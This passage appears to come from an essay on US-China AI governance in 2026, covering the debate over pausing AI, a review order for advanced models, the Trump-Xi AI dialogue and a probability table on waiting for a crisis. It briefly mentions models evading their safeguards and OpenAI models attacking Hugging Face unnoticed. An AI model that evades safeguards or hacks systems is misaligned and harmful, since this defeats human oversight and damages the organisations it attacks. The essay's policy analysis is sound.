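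Sacks also suspected the companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump had the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly both protect these companies and ruin them. Some of the companies' motives are probably commercial, but a company that fears lawsuits over its product may have good reason to think the product is dangerous.

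### The American government's response

Trump answered the executives on 13 September. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the country could have guardrails, but that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a hoax. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

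Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, had given a different reason on 8 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Because this objection depends on what China would do, a verified Chinese promise to slow down might answer it. Such a promise would not answer Trump's objection, which is that the danger is imaginary. But Bessent added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters". A government that cares so much about relative gains would be reluctant to accept even a small risk of Chinese cheating.

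China had its own conditions. In a post that many observers took as a signal before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, and said the United States must first prove that any rules would bind its own companies. As in 1946, each side wanted the other to show good faith first.

Yet fear had already changed American policy at home. Trump began his second term by ordering officials to end his predecessor's AI rules. In June 2026 he signed an order under which the National Security Agency identifies the most advanced models, and developers can voluntarily submit them for review before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change partly to evidence of models evading their safeguards and to the hacking abilities of Mythos. The change also followed a dispute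 with Anthropic over military uses of AI. That summer the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own models.

These measures were a real departure from the administration's earlier policy, but they gave more power over AI to the American government and none to an international body. Fear of a technology can lead a government to tighten its own control over it, which may leave the rivalry between states unchanged or make it worse.

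Some American politicians wanted more. The Democratic congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed the employees' statement and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate, which they said was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But Congress remained divided, and less than seven weeks before the midterm elections, Garekar found no firm plans to regulate.

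### The Trump-Xi summit

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. The agreement set no limits on the development of AI.

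The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which overstates their ambition. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the talks concerned systems far more capable than people. China called them simply an AI dialogue in its announcement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes.

On 10 November Bessent said another meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen, during a regional summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two countries planned to share methods for testing models. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come. Neither government had said publicly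 who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

A think tank had set out beforehand what a successful round of talks might achieve. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results:

1. An emergency line for urgent concerns about AI safety.
2. A shared definition of a genuine security threat from AI.
3. A working group on pacing development, with a date for its next meeting.
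4. A joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control.
5. A presidential statement on the risk of losing control.

The September announcements delivered the first and part of the third, because the two governments agreed to keep talking but did not say they would discuss pacing.

Realists see this as what their theory predicts. Both governments accepted measures that required them to give up almost nothing and refused to limit a technology they consider decisive. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she says.

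Supporters of an agreement can point out that two rivals had put the dangers of AI on a presidential agenda, though many people had recently thought those dangers fanciful. Xi opened the summit by saying that AI must always remain under human control. The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party has selfish reasons to want this, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the party's rule. It adds that Chinese leaders probably worry more about a rushed American model than about their own companies' systems.

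The summit does little to settle the dispute. American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024, so talks alone are not new. An incident channel fits either view, because the superpowers kept building weapons after they set up their hotline. An agreement that required either government to give up something it valued would be stronger evidence for the supporters. But when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

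### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House thinks rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. It imagines AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that provoke a deadly response, or an accident that reveals how little control people have. In such a crisis, governments would have to decide quickly, opponents would find it harder to block action, and coordination would start to look like a solution. Chatham House cites two precedents. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety and openness, and the financial crisis of 2008 led to stricter rules for banks.

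Both examples support a modest version of the claim, since governments cooperated more after each crisis but did not hand a vital technology to an international authority. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that required them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. But each country kept control of its own reactors, as each kept control of its own banks after 2008.

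Hiroshima is the closest precedent for radical control, and it counts against the claim that fear can move governments to accept it. Governments had seen what the bomb could do before they began talks on controlling it, and the talks still failed. Governments can also reach agreements without a disaster. In 1959 the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica and allowed inspections there. That treaty was easier because none of them had much to lose. A crisis would not be enough to make powerful states agree to a real sacrifice, though it may well be necessary.

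A crisis could also drive governments apart. Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's models had attacked it. If an American model had broken into a Chinese power company in the same way, Beijing might have suspected the American government and retaliated. The incident channel could help if the developer noticed the mistake and told its own government in time.

The more serious objection is that the first crisis may be an irreversible disaster. If limited accidents are four times as common as irreversible disasters, there is an 80% chance that a limited one will come first. Governments would then need time to reach an agreement, and an irreversible disaster could still happen in the meantime. The table assumes that the first limited accident persuades them to start negotiating, and that the risk of an irreversible disaster is 10% a year until they reach an agreement.

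| Limited accidents for each irreversible disaster | Chance that a limited accident comes first | Chance of an agreement in time if it takes one year | Chance if it takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 39% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 47% |
| 9 | 90% | 81% | 53% |

In this example, being able to act within a year matters more than getting many warnings. Governments that need one year to act and get two limited accidents for each disaster do better than governments that need five years and get nine. Chatham House similarly warns that a world that waits for a crisis without preparing will probably get badly designed rules.

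This is also the best argument for what the AI companies' employees requested in July. A government that doubts it could reach any agreement today still has a reason to develop ways of verifying and enforcing one, because it may need them at short notice. But preparation helps only if a limited accident comes first. The middle row of the table gives a 20% chance that the irreversible disaster happens before governments begin to negotiate.
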